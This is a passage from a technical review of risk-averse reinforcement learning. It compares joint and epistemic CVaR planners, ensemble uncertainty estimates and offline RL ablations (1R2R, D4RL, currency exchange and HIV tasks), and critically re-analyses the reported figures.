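Keeping the posterior was not enough to produce a good policy. Rigter and colleagues also trained a policy by gradient steps on the same joint objective, with the agent's beliefs as an input, but it settled on a poor solution with a CVaR of 2.90 at $\alpha = 0.03$. Dynamic programming over the full Bayes-adaptive problem reached 10.00 but took 8,620 seconds. The tree search took 17.9 seconds per game at that level, so it takes less total time only for fewer than about 480 games.

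The test strongly favours planners that keep a posterior. For an agent that bets the same amount every round, uncertainty about $p$ accounts for 86% of the variance of the return, so a planner that ignores this uncertainty misses most of the risk. The planner's prior is also exactly right, because the experimenters drew every game from it.

These results depend on the prior. Under a Beta(10, 1) prior, which has the same mean, six straight losses have a probability of 1 in 8,008, about 150 times less than under the prior in the experiment. The adversary could then raise that probability to only 0.4%. An agent that held this belief while the games came from Beta(10/11, 1/11) would also keep a posterior and apply joint CVaR, but it would be badly unprepared for the losing games.

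### Car navigation

In the other task, a car drives to a destination over highways, main roads, streets and lanes. The drive along each section of road is fast, medium or slow, and the car gets 80 points on arrival, minus the total time. The probabilities of the three times are unknown and are the same for all roads of one type. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1, 1 and 0.4, so the prior chance of a slow section is one in six.

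| Road type | Fast | Medium | Slow | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 4.25 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 4.67 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 5.58 |
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.17 |

Rigter and colleagues give the times and the prior, from which the averages can be calculated. Highways are the fastest choice on average but also the riskiest.

Here too, one slow highway section makes further slow sections more likely. The probability of three in a row is 0.5% under the averaged model and 3.7% under the prior. After one slow section, the probability that the next is also slow rises from 17% to 41%, and the expected time per highway section rises from 4.25 to 8.3. A planner that updates its beliefs can then move to a main road, while the averaged-model planner still uses an expected time of 4.25.

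| Planner | CVaR at 0.03 | CVaR at 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CVaR, $\alpha = 0.03$ | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
| Averaged model, $\alpha = 0.03$ | 20.65 | 26.11 | 30.13 |
| Joint CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Averaged model, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 4.20 | 20.42 | 36.64 |
| Risk-neutral | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$ the joint planner reaches a CVaR of 27.76, against 20.42 for the averaged-model planner. The risk-neutral planner, which learns from the roads it drives on, has a CVaR of 21.46, about the same as the averaged-model planner's, and its average return is 13.5 points higher. In this task, caution about luck within one model greatly lowered the average return and did not improve CVaR beyond what learning alone achieved.

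That conclusion doesn't hold at $\alpha = 0.03$, where the averaged-model planner scores 20.65, far above the risk-neutral planner's 5.56 and not far below the joint planner's 23.51. Its policy for 0.03 also has a CVaR at 0.2 of 26.11, much better than the policy it computed for 0.2. The averaged model understates how often slow sections occur together, so its planner has to be given a smaller $\alpha$ than the intended one, and nobody would know how much smaller without the posterior. The planner may also have scored lower because it computes its policy with the flawed recursion of Chow and colleagues.

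The joint planner accounts in advance for slow sections clustering, and it can change roads after encountering one, but these results don't separate the two advantages. Separating them would take a planner that used the posterior to choose a route and then kept to it, which the study doesn't include. The study also has no planner that maximises epistemic CVaR, so it doesn't show whether a planner should account for the randomness within each model or average it out.

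### Bayesian risk MDPs with 5 to 100 records

Lin and colleagues tested their nested version of epistemic CVaR on fixed datasets of different sizes to show how its caution changes with more data. Their gambler also plays six rounds, but starts with 60 units and stakes up to 5 per round. Each bet either wins twice the stake or loses the stake, so betting is favourable whenever the chance of winning exceeds one third. The gambler has a uniform prior over six possible chances of winning (0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9), and the true value is either 0.45 or 0.55.

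Lin and colleagues gave each planner 5, 10 or 100 past results and repeated this with 100 independent datasets. The table gives the average gain when the true chance is 0.45. Staking 5 every time gives the best possible gain, 10.5.

| Planner | 5 records | 10 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested epistemic CVaR, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 7.83 | 8.82 | 9.26 |
| Single best estimate | 5.88 | 6.30 | 9.45 |
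| Nested worst case | 2.12 | 2.38 | 1.15 |
| Distributionally robust | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the number of records grew from 5 to 100, the CVaR planner's shortfall from the best possible gain fell from 2.67 to 1.24. The shortfall of the planner that uses only its single best estimate fell from 4.62 to 1.05, so with 100 records caution no longer helped. When the true chance was 0.55, the two planners had similar gains at every number of records, such as 17.83 and 17.95 out of a possible 19.5 with 10 records.

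These shortfalls need not follow the $1/\sqrt N$ law, which describes the penalty on the value of a fixed policy. Once betting is favourable under the posterior even after the penalty, the gambler stakes the maximum, and any remaining caution causes no shortfall.

The CVaR planner also gave steadier results when there were few records. With 10 records, the variance of its performance across datasets was 9.92, against 26.46 for the single estimate. This variance measures how much a policy's quality depends on which data the planner received, so it captures epistemic risk and excludes luck during play.

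It is less clear that caution produced the gain. Suppose the record shows 3 wins in 10. The planner that uses the single estimate, 0.30, never bets. The posterior over the six candidates has a mean of 0.36, so a Bayesian planner without caution would bet the maximum at once. The mean over the worst 60% of the posterior is 0.28, so a planner that applied the CVaR to a single bet would hold back. Lin and colleagues report that after misleading records their gambler also held back at first, and began to bet once new results had improved its posterior.

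In this case, the CVaR planner's caution only delayed it, because the prior and learning during the game let it recover. Caution about the chance of winning could never raise the average gain in these tests, because betting is favourable under both true values. The comparison doesn't include a planner that maximises return CVaR. It also lacks a risk-neutral planner with the same posterior, which would have shown how much the caution reduced the average gain.

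Learning is unusually easy in this game because the gambler sees the result of every round, whether or not it bets. In Wang and Zhou's 2025 bandit test, by contrast, the agents learned only about the actions they took.

The planners that assume the worst candidate gained almost nothing at any size. A true worst-case planner would never bet, because Bayes' rule leaves some probability on the candidate 0.1 however long the record gets. Its caution does not shrink with data, unlike that of the planner at $\alpha = 0.6$. The nested worst-case planner's small gains probably come from the solver rounding the posterior to steps of 0.1.

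The last column of the table is less reliable than it looks. The single-estimate planner's average of 9.45 and its reported variance match exactly what it would get by sitting out in 10 of the 100 datasets. With 100 recorded rounds per dataset and a true chance of 0.45, it should wrongly sit out in only about 1 dataset in 100. With 10 recorded rounds, it sat out in 40 datasets, whereas about 27 would be expected. The study may therefore make the single estimate look worse than it is.

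### Ordering stock

Lin and colleagues' second test is a warehouse problem in which each unsold unit costs 4 per period and each unit of unmet demand costs 6. Demand follows a Poisson distribution, cut off at 20 units, with an unknown rate. The manager considers seven rates from 4 to 16, and the true rate is 12. With 10 records, the average costs over six periods were as follows.

| Planner | Average cost | Variance across datasets |
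|---|---|---|
| Nested epistemic CVaR, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 81.63 | 5.15 |
| Nested worst case | 83.25 | 3.46 |
| Single best estimate | 84.44 | 54.17 |
| Distributionally robust | 99.77 | 0.00 |

The CVaR planner cut the average cost by 3% and the variance by a factor of ten. Even the nested worst case did better than the single estimate, so strong caution did little harm here, whereas in the betting game it gave up nearly the whole gain. The distributionally robust planner plans for one extreme rate without revising it, and it had the highest cost.

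Here too, the true rate is one of the listed candidates and demand is Poisson. Customers who order in bursts would break the Poisson assumption, as in the earlier example of a posterior that becomes too narrow. For a warehouse that holds at most 15 units, the exact solution took 2,951 seconds, over a thousand times as long as planning with the single estimate. A faster approximation took 225 seconds and reached an average cost of 83.55.

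Wang and Zhou (2023) include the risk-neutral Bayesian comparison that Lin and colleagues left out. In one of their games, the player tosses ten coins with an unknown chance of heads and may guess whether the next toss will show more heads or fewer. A correct guess wins 1, and a wrong guess or a tie loses 1. The unknown chance matters most when the last count was near the middle. After a toss with 4 heads, guessing "more" gains 0.25 on average if the coins are fair but loses 0.27 if they land heads 40% of the time, so a cautious player may choose not to guess.

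Wang and Zhou updated the posterior as new observations arrived and compared the agents at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.4. With the right class of models and the same posterior, the agents that applied CVaR or the value at risk to the posterior earned less on average than the risk-neutral Bayesian agent, but their results varied less. The same happened in an inventory problem.

Both cautious agents overtook two distributionally robust agents as data accumulated. The robust agents planned for the worst distribution within a fixed distance of a reference distribution. That distance could have been reduced as the data grew, so the result supports updating the level of caution, but is little evidence on whether CVaR is better than planning for the worst case.

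Wang and Zhou also trained inventory policies once on a small fixed dataset and then ran them under several demand rates. When average demand was below 3 units, the mean of the problem's demand distribution, the policies based on CVaR or value at risk earned more than the risk-neutral policy but less than the robust ones. At higher demand, the CVaR and value-at-risk policies earned more than the robust ones. The posterior in that test gives every next state its own probability, so planning always accounted for a possible drop in demand.

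In all of these studies, Bayes' rule gives the posterior exactly, up to rounding, whereas a planner that uses neural networks has to rely on disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

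## Measurement studies: can the two uncertainties be told apart

A planner that uses neural networks usually estimates both model uncertainty and randomness with the same set of networks. Several studies compare such estimates with exact answers or with the networks' actual errors.

### How an ensemble splits its uncertainty

The usual procedure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), and recent work such as *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) still follows it. A researcher draws several training sets from the recorded transitions, at random and with replacement, and fits one network to each. For a given state and action, network $i$ predicts a normal distribution over the next state, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Training minimises the average over the data of

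$$\frac{(s'-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}+\log\sigma_i^2 .$$

The first term penalises a recorded next state $s'$ that lies far from the mean relative to the predicted variance. The second stops the network from shrinking the first by predicting a huge variance everywhere. If all $M$ networks have equal weight, the law of total variance splits the variance of their combined prediction:

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{read as aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{read as epistemic}} .$$

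Suppose five networks predict positions of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with variance 0.25. The average predicted variance is 0.25 and the variance of the five predicted positions is 0.02, so by this estimate uncertainty about the model accounts for 7% of the total variance.

The first label is correct only if each network's mean is correct. For a fixed mean, the training loss is smallest when $\sigma_i^2$ equals the average squared distance between $s'$ and that mean. If the true noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the mean is off by $b$, the fitted variance is $\sigma^2+b^2$, so the model's error counts as noise. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows this on synthetic data with almost no noise, where a deep ensemble with a systematic bias gave a large aleatoric estimate and a small epistemic one.

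Some code loses the aleatoric uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published method that models a four-legged robot with five networks and penalises the reward wherever they disagree. The training loss is the squared distance between the recorded state and a random sample from the predicted distribution. On average this equals the squared error of the mean, plus the true noise variance, plus the predicted variance $\sigma_i^2$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma_i$ is zero, however noisy the robot is. The released method uses only the disagreement, but a planner that computed return CVaR from these networks would treat the robot as nearly deterministic.

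### From next states to returns

CVaR depends on the uncertainty of returns, not of single steps. The direct way to measure this is to simulate many episodes of the policy in each network and average the returns for each network. The differences between the averages are the epistemic part, and the spread of returns within each network is the aleatoric part. Each episode has to stay in one network, because switching networks at every step turns a lasting error into noise that averages out.

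Singh found a related flaw in the robot code. At every step it feeds the average of the five predictions back to all five networks, so their differences cannot build up as the real error does. After 100 steps, the true state was within one standard deviation of the forecast in 4.6% of cases, against 68% for a calibrated normal prediction. When each network continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. Random motion, which the networks' disagreement is not meant to cover, would explain some shortfall, but not the large difference between the two ways of running the networks.

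Simulating every network is expensive. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) instead passes uncertainty from state to state with a recursion that gives an upper bound on the posterior variance of a policy's value. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a version that gives the variance itself. Let $\bar P_\pi(s,x)$ be the probability, in the average of the candidate models, that the policy leads from state $s$ to state $x$ in one step. The posterior variance $U(s)$ of the value of state $s$ then satisfies

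$$U(s)=\gamma^2\Big[u(s)+\sum_x \bar P_\pi(s,x)\,U(x)\Big].$$

The local term $u(s)$ is the variance of the next state's average value under the averaged model, minus the variance due to chance within each candidate model, averaged over the models.

Luis and colleagues checked the equation on a small process with four equally likely models. Their numbers match a process that reaches a second state with probability 0.7 or 0.6, where that state is worth 50 or 40 and everything else is worth nothing. The starting state is then worth 35, 28, 30 or 24, depending on the model. The new equation gives the exact variance of these values, 15.7, while the tightest earlier bound gives 21.3.

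The bound is too high because, when it passes the second state's variance of 25 back to the start, it multiplies it by 0.65, the average chance of reaching that state. The start's value is the chance of reaching the state times the state's value, so the correct multiplier is the average of the squared chance, 0.425. The bound therefore counts luck in reaching the state as uncertainty about the model. If the planner treats the values as normally distributed, its epistemic CVaR penalty is 16% too large.

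The equation is exact only if the posterior treats transitions in different states as independent and no episode revisits a state. Neural networks share weights across states, which breaks the first condition and can produce negative variances. Luis and colleagues therefore set a minimum value for $u$, usually zero. They judged the neural version by the learning speed of agents that seek out uncertain states. On a pendulum task, it beat the version based on the earlier bound at all three levels of added noise, but averaging over the networks was also a strong baseline. These results suggest that filtering out noise helps, but they don't show that the variances were accurate. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) extends the theorem to the values of individual actions.

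In small problems, the two uncertainties can be separated without simulating episodes. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, drew models from a Dirichlet posterior and solved for the exact mean and variance of the return in each. With transition matrix $\mathbf T$ and rewards $\mathbf r$, the means are $(\mathbf I-\gamma\mathbf T)^{-1}\mathbf r$. The variances are $(\mathbf I-\gamma^2\mathbf T)^{-1}\mathbf c$, where $\mathbf c$ holds the variance that each state's next transition adds. They tested this on a grid with a cliff, where a random push moves the agent down with a set probability. At every push probability, the epistemic part became small as the dataset grew. The aleatoric part was larger when pushes were more frequent.

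That test takes the posterior as its reference, so it can't reveal a bad prior. Applying the same method to intensive-care records, with 752 patient states and 25 treatments, did reveal one. Under a symmetric prior tuned to the data, the posterior in one state favoured a treatment that had failed in all of its few attempts over one that had been tried many times and rarely succeeded. The prior had given the rarely tried treatment a large chance of leading to unobserved next states. Valdettaro and Faisal then allowed only death and the observed next states as outcomes.

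### Why a return distribution misses ignorance

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the quantiles of the return for each state and action, and averaging the lowest quantiles gives return CVaR. But the quantiles describe only the spread of returns under the model that generated them. A model fitted to 5 successes in 10 trials and one fitted to 5,000 in 10,000 both give a success rate of 50%, so a perfectly trained network predicts the same distribution for both, even though the first estimate is much less certain.

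An ensemble of such networks does not solve this if all of them learn from the same model. Valdettaro and Faisal trained an ensemble for a fixed policy in each of several models, which were fitted to the observed frequencies in datasets of different sizes. The smallest dataset had 25 recorded transitions, although the grid has 80 possible ones. The disagreement between the networks ended up small in every case and followed the training loss, so it measured how far training had progressed.

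Away from the data, the quantiles can also be spread out because the network has fitted them badly. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates this from real noise with two networks, $A$ and $B$, drawn approximately from the posterior over network weights. If $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are their predictions for quantile $i$, the estimates are

$$\text{epistemic}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A-y_i^B)^2\big],\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\text{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,y_i^B\big).$$

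Independent fitting errors make the two networks' predictions differ, so half the squared difference estimates the variance of those errors. The errors tend to cancel in the covariance between the predictions, which leaves the spread that both networks share.

The test used a 2 × 5 grid where the short route runs along a ledge and wind blows the agent off with probability 5%. The short route returns 4.8 on average, and the safe route always returns 4. Agents that subtracted a multiple of the estimated noise learned the safe route. The agent that estimated noise from the covariance between the two networks' quantiles fell off less during training than one that used the variance of a single network's quantiles. The single-network variance overstated the noise, and that agent took longer to find the safe route. The comparison measured falls, not the accuracy of the estimates. Both networks train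 on the same targets, which come partly from another network's predictions, so an error in those targets does not make the two networks disagree. The paper describes its epistemic estimate as covering only one step.

### Why networks trained alike agree

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that training can determine how much an ensemble's networks disagree, regardless of how much there is left to learn. If training always finds the single best predictor for the data, every network converges to it and the disagreement vanishes, even when there is still much to learn.

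The other case is a linear model $x^\top w$ with more weights than data points, no noise, and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that appear in the data. The other components keep their random starting values, so the trained models' predictions at $x$ have variance $\tau^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$, where $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ outside the data's directions. Doubling $\tau$ quadruples this variance even if the data stay the same.

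In the linear case, the variance exactly equals the posterior variance of an agent whose prior over the weights is the starting distribution. It is zero along familiar directions and grows along unfamiliar ones, so it still ranks inputs sensibly. But its size is right only if $\tau$ matches the likely size of the true weights, and people usually choose $\tau$ to make training work.

Training on different samples of the data doesn't turn the networks into posterior samples either. If a harmful transition never occurs in 100 trials, it never occurs in any resample of those trials, so models fitted to the resampled frequencies all give it probability 0. In the earlier example, epistemic CVaR over the exact posterior still allowed for a probability of 3.9%. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 networks separately, each as a best fit to the dataset, and gives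 them equal probabilities before reweighting them. Reweighting can't add a possibility that all the networks lack.

Shared errors also appear outside reinforcement learning. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that strongly correlated networks give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the ensemble members' predictions still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew.

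In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 methods separate the two uncertainties. They used 13 datasets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, for which they could compute the posterior. For squared error, their reference for epistemic uncertainty is the posterior variance of the true function plus the squared gap between the method's prediction and the posterior mean. Most methods' estimates tracked the variance more closely than the full reference, so they did not capture the bias in the methods' own predictions. Two methods that use Gaussian processes, which model a distribution over functions directly, came closest to the full reference.

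Other authors doubt that the two uncertainties can be separated, because their estimates often rise and fall together. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites a deep ensemble for image classification whose two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. In *HybridFlow* (2025), a regression method gave less correlated estimates than standard training did. But correlation is a weak test, because even correct estimates can be perfectly correlated. If the agent has $n$ samples of every action, the standard error of each average is $\sigma_A/\sqrt n$, which is proportional to the aleatoric uncertainty $\sigma_A$. The two can still differ tenfold in size, and more data shrinks only the standard error.

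### Ranking errors and measuring their size

Disagreement within Singh's robot ensemble ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. Multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor at each horizon corrected the coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. These results come from one robot, one gait and ten 20-second episodes, which may have been in the model's training data.

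A ranking that is good near the training data may not hold far from it. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which studies models that predict compressed features of a scene, the rank correlation was 0.678 when actions came from a policy for the task and 0.027 when they were random. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that researchers often treat agreement between networks in such models as evidence about the real environment, but this agreement shows only that the networks have learned the compressed dynamics well. In fluid dynamics, *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found that a deep ensemble was overconfident at the border of its training data, though only an exact Gaussian process estimated the uncertainty better overall.

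An error in the scale of the ensemble's spread matters more for epistemic CVaR than for a reward penalty. A planner can multiply a penalty by any weight, which corrects a spread that is too small by a constant factor. Epistemic CVaR has no such weight, and because it can't go below the worst network's prediction, lowering $\alpha$ can't make up for predictions that are too close together.

### Where the caution goes

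Mistaking one uncertainty for the other matters most when a planner treats the two risks differently. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) gave each risk its own coefficient in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Their dynamics model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. It also takes a random input that lets it represent noise of almost any shape. Uncertainty about the weights is the epistemic part, and the random input plus a small residual noise is the aleatoric part.

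They compared the split with one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard. One setting of their approximation gave a similar split and two others did not. For the same class of networks, *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a common approximation reproduced the training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately, so a good fit does not show that the split is accurate.

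Written for rewards, the objective of Depeweg and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}[G]-\sum_t\sqrt{w_E^2\,\text{Epi}_t+w_A^2\,\text{Alea}_t},$$

where $\text{Epi}_t$ and $\text{Alea}_t$ are the two parts of the variance of the reward at step $t$, and $w_E$ and $w_A$ are the weights. They trained policies on fixed datasets, ran them in the true simulators, and measured model bias as the squared gap between predicted and actual average cost, summed over steps. If the true network weights follow the approximate posterior, the expected bias equals the sum of the $\text{Epi}_t$.

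On a simulator with properties of real industrial systems, policies trained without a risk term had both high bias and high cost. The best trade-off between the two came from penalising only epistemic uncertainty, and adding an aleatoric penalty made results worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best trade-off came from a heavy aleatoric weight of 7.5. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence affects costs most in the noisy regions. Some of the model's error may also have ended up in the aleatoric estimate, though their experiment doesn't test this.

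For example, suppose an action reliably returns 10 in some states and −10 in very similar ones, and the networks are too smooth to represent the jump. They all predict about 0, with a fitted noise of 10 and a disagreement of 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, epistemic CVaR subtracts only 1.76, so the planner greatly overestimates the return in the bad states. Return CVaR subtracts 17.55, which is enough to cover the error, but it also discourages the action in the states where it reliably returns 10. More data would shrink the disagreement further, but the fitted noise would stay near 10 unless the networks could represent the jump.

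## Offline reinforcement learning benchmarks with one kind of caution removed

Offline reinforcement learning is a direct test of these ideas. The agent cannot try out its actions, so it cannot correct the model errors it exploits, and protection against them has to come from training. Researchers can measure how much each part of a method contributes by training without that part and running the resulting policy in the true simulator.

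### How 1R2R trains a policy

Rigter and colleagues built an algorithm called 1R2R on the idea that a single use of CVaR can handle both model error and random events. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It trains seven networks on the dataset, keeps the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions, and treats those five as equally probable.
2. It starts from a recorded state and lets the current policy choose an action.
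3. It draws ten candidate next states, each from a randomly chosen network.
4. It ranks the candidates by their estimated value, discards the best ones and picks one of the rest at random. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it discards three.
5. It stores the result as a synthetic transition and continues from there, for one or five steps in total.
6. It updates the policy and the value estimates on batches that are half real and half synthetic.

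The fourth step applies the dual form of CVaR to a small sample. Each of the ten candidates starts with probability 1/10, and at $\alpha = 0.7$ this can rise to at most 1/7, so all the probability can go to the seven worst. If the networks disagree about the next state, or if every network predicts a lot of noise, the candidates lie far apart and the agent loses a lot of value by discarding the best three.

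In a one-step example, the reward equals the next state. Plain averaging picks action 1, which lies outside the dataset. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ instead picks −0.35, which is less noisy than 0.4, the action in the dataset with the highest average reward.

1R2R in effect applies joint CVaR at every step, with a newly drawn model each time. This repetition makes its levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 more cautious than they look. Suppose the value of the next state is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 at every step. Dropping the best of ten candidates ($\alpha = 0.9$) then lowers the average by 0.17. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 17 over a long episode, whereas static CVaR at level 0.1 would subtract about 12. The penalty in 1R2R is smaller for actions in the dataset, because the half of each batch that comes from real data keeps its lucky outcomes.

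### Robots that move without noise

The main tests use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, which have deterministic dynamics. The data come from a random policy, a half-trained policy ("medium"), all the experience collected while training that policy ("medium-replay"), or a mixture of the medium policy and an expert ("medium-expert"). A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

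Rigter and colleagues tested two reduced versions of their algorithm. One keeps the ensemble but discards no candidates, so it is not risk-averse. The other keeps the CVaR weights but has only one network, so it can be cautious only about the noise that this network predicts.

Training diverged (the value estimates grew uncontrollably in at least one of five runs) on the random data for Hopper and Walker2D, both with one network and with an ensemble but no risk aversion. The single-network result suggests that the policy needs protection from model uncertainty, but neither the ensemble nor risk aversion was enough alone to prevent divergence.

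The ranking is not consistent across the other datasets. On medium-expert data, the ensemble without risk aversion scored 87.8 on HalfCheetah and 88.6 on Hopper, while the single risk-averse network scored 73.0 and 45.8. On Walker2D, the ensemble diverged and the single network scored 58.2. On medium-replay Hopper data, removing risk aversion cut the score from 92.9 to 55.3.

The absence of noise also makes the single-network version hard to interpret. Any noise the network predicted reflected its own error, so its supposed aversion to aleatoric risk was partly an aversion to model error.

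### Currency exchange and HIV treatment

In two other tasks, the environment itself is random. In currency exchange, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. In HIV treatment, it sets the doses of two drugs over 50 periods of 20 days, and the drugs' efficacy varies. The scores below are static CVaR at level 0.1 and the average.

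The table also includes CODAC and RAMBO for comparison. CODAC makes the policy averse to return risk and separately penalises actions outside the data. A similar method, ORAAC, did badly on both tasks. RAMBO trains against a model that an adversary makes pessimistic, but it maximises the average return.

| Method | Currency: CVaR | Currency: average | HIV: CVaR | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
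| Full 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Single network, risk-averse | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Ensemble, no risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In currency exchange, using a single network reduced performance only slightly. Model error was probably small, because the exchange rate moves the same way whatever the agent does and the state has only three variables, so one network can learn the dynamics well. Removing risk aversion halved the CVaR but greatly increased the average return, presumably because the agent waited for a better rate. RAMBO, which guards against model error, behaved almost identically to the agent without risk aversion.

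A very simple policy matches the best CVaR score in that task. An agent that converts everything at the first step receives 100 times the initial rate, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. Its average is 100 units and its CVaR at 0.1 is $100 - 1.755 \times 5 = 91.2$. On the benchmark's scale, where 135 units count as 100, these become 74.1 and 67.6, which match CODAC's scores to within 0.1. A policy that needs no model therefore slightly beats 1R2R on this measure, so the task is a very weak test of protection from a wrong model.

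The HIV results show a gain from both parts of 1R2R, but it is uncertain. Across five training runs, the CVaR had a standard deviation of 21.9 without risk aversion and 12.4 with the single network, compared with 0.5 for the full method. Rigter and colleagues report that training became unstable in some runs of an ablated version. Without risk aversion, four runs at about 51 and one near 0 would produce the mean of 41.2 and roughly the reported spread. Risk aversion may therefore have helped mainly by preventing failed training runs rather than by steering the policy away from noisy treatments. RAMBO, which is cautious about the model, did nearly as well as 1R2R.

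Rigter and colleagues also applied random forces to Hopper and Walker2D. On the medium-replay data for Hopper with strong forces, 1R2R reached a CVaR (the average score over the worst tenth of episodes) of 51.4, against 30.5 without risk aversion. It did badly on the mixed medium-expert data. For Walker2D with strong forces, its CVaR was 10.8, against 60.2 for TD3+BC, which maximises the average return while keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. In this case, imitating the data protected the worst episodes far better than optimising CVaR did. Rigter and colleagues point to earlier findings that model-based methods struggle with such mixtures.

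### What these comparisons leave open

None of the 1R2R versions tested was averse to epistemic risk alone. Such a version could, for example, use epistemic CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$, which would drop the most optimistic of the five networks. RAMBO is a rough substitute for it, but differs from 1R2R in many other ways.

Replacing five networks with one changes the model's accuracy as well as the kind of risk. The errors of several networks partly cancel, and a policy that has to do well in all five cannot gain much from the mistakes of one. Lobo and colleagues proved that averaging over a correct posterior removes the optimizer's curse without CVaR, so some of the ensemble's benefit may come from averaging.

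Performance also depended on the real transitions in the training batches. When Rigter and colleagues trained on synthetic data only, the CVaR for Walker2D with strong forces and medium-replay data fell from 46.0 to 1.8. This weakens their claim that risk aversion alone is enough to keep a policy away from poorly covered regions. Enlarging the ensemble from 5 to 15 networks gave similar or slightly worse results on most datasets, although better uncertainty estimates should have helped if disagreement among the networks explained the method's performance.

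Rigter and colleagues chose the rollout length and $\alpha$ separately for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment. On 9 of the 12 noise-free datasets, the best $\alpha$ was 0.9, the mildest they tried. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but an offline user with only a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's records, could not choose $\alpha$ like this.

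Finally, the training objective was nested CVaR, but the score was static CVaR. A nested level of 0.5 or 0.7 has no fixed relation to the worst tenth of episodes, so $\alpha$ served as a tuning parameter rather than a share of outcomes.

### Caution about the value estimates alone

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) comes closer to the missing version. The method has no dynamics model. It trains several critics, networks that estimate the expected return of each action, and measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of their estimates. Because critics estimate averages, noisy returns do not automatically make an action look worse.

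An earlier method, SAC-N, values each action at the lowest estimate among its critics, which ignores how the errors are related across actions. In the earlier example of left and right, each action has a worst value of 0, so SAC-N would also value a coin toss between them at 0. Chenreddy and Delage instead use the set of action values that is worst for the policy as a whole, so the coin toss gets 5, the same as under epistemic CVaR.

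Their main version puts an ellipsoid around the critics' average estimates $\mu$, shaped by the covariance $\Sigma$ between them. For a policy with action probabilities $\pi$, the lowest value in the ellipsoid is

$$\pi^\top\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi},$$

where $\Upsilon$ sets the ellipsoid's size. If the estimates are normally distributed, epistemic CVaR is the same expression with $k_\alpha$ in place of $\Upsilon$. The method is then epistemic CVaR under another name, applied at every step. It is also more cautious than its setting suggests. An ellipsoid that covers 90% of a normal distribution corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.04$ for two actions and $\alpha \approx 0.007$ for four.

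Chenreddy and Delage used policies with different risk tolerances to generate datasets of different sizes. The table gives average scores, where 100 is the score of a reference policy trained with access to the environment.

| Task | Recorded transitions | SAC-N | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 10 per state | 47 | 60 |
| | 100 per state | 96 | 98 |
| | 1,000 per state | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 |
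| | 10,000 | 96 | 100 |
| | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 97 |
| | 10,000 | 93 | 101 |
| | 100,000 | 98 | 104 |

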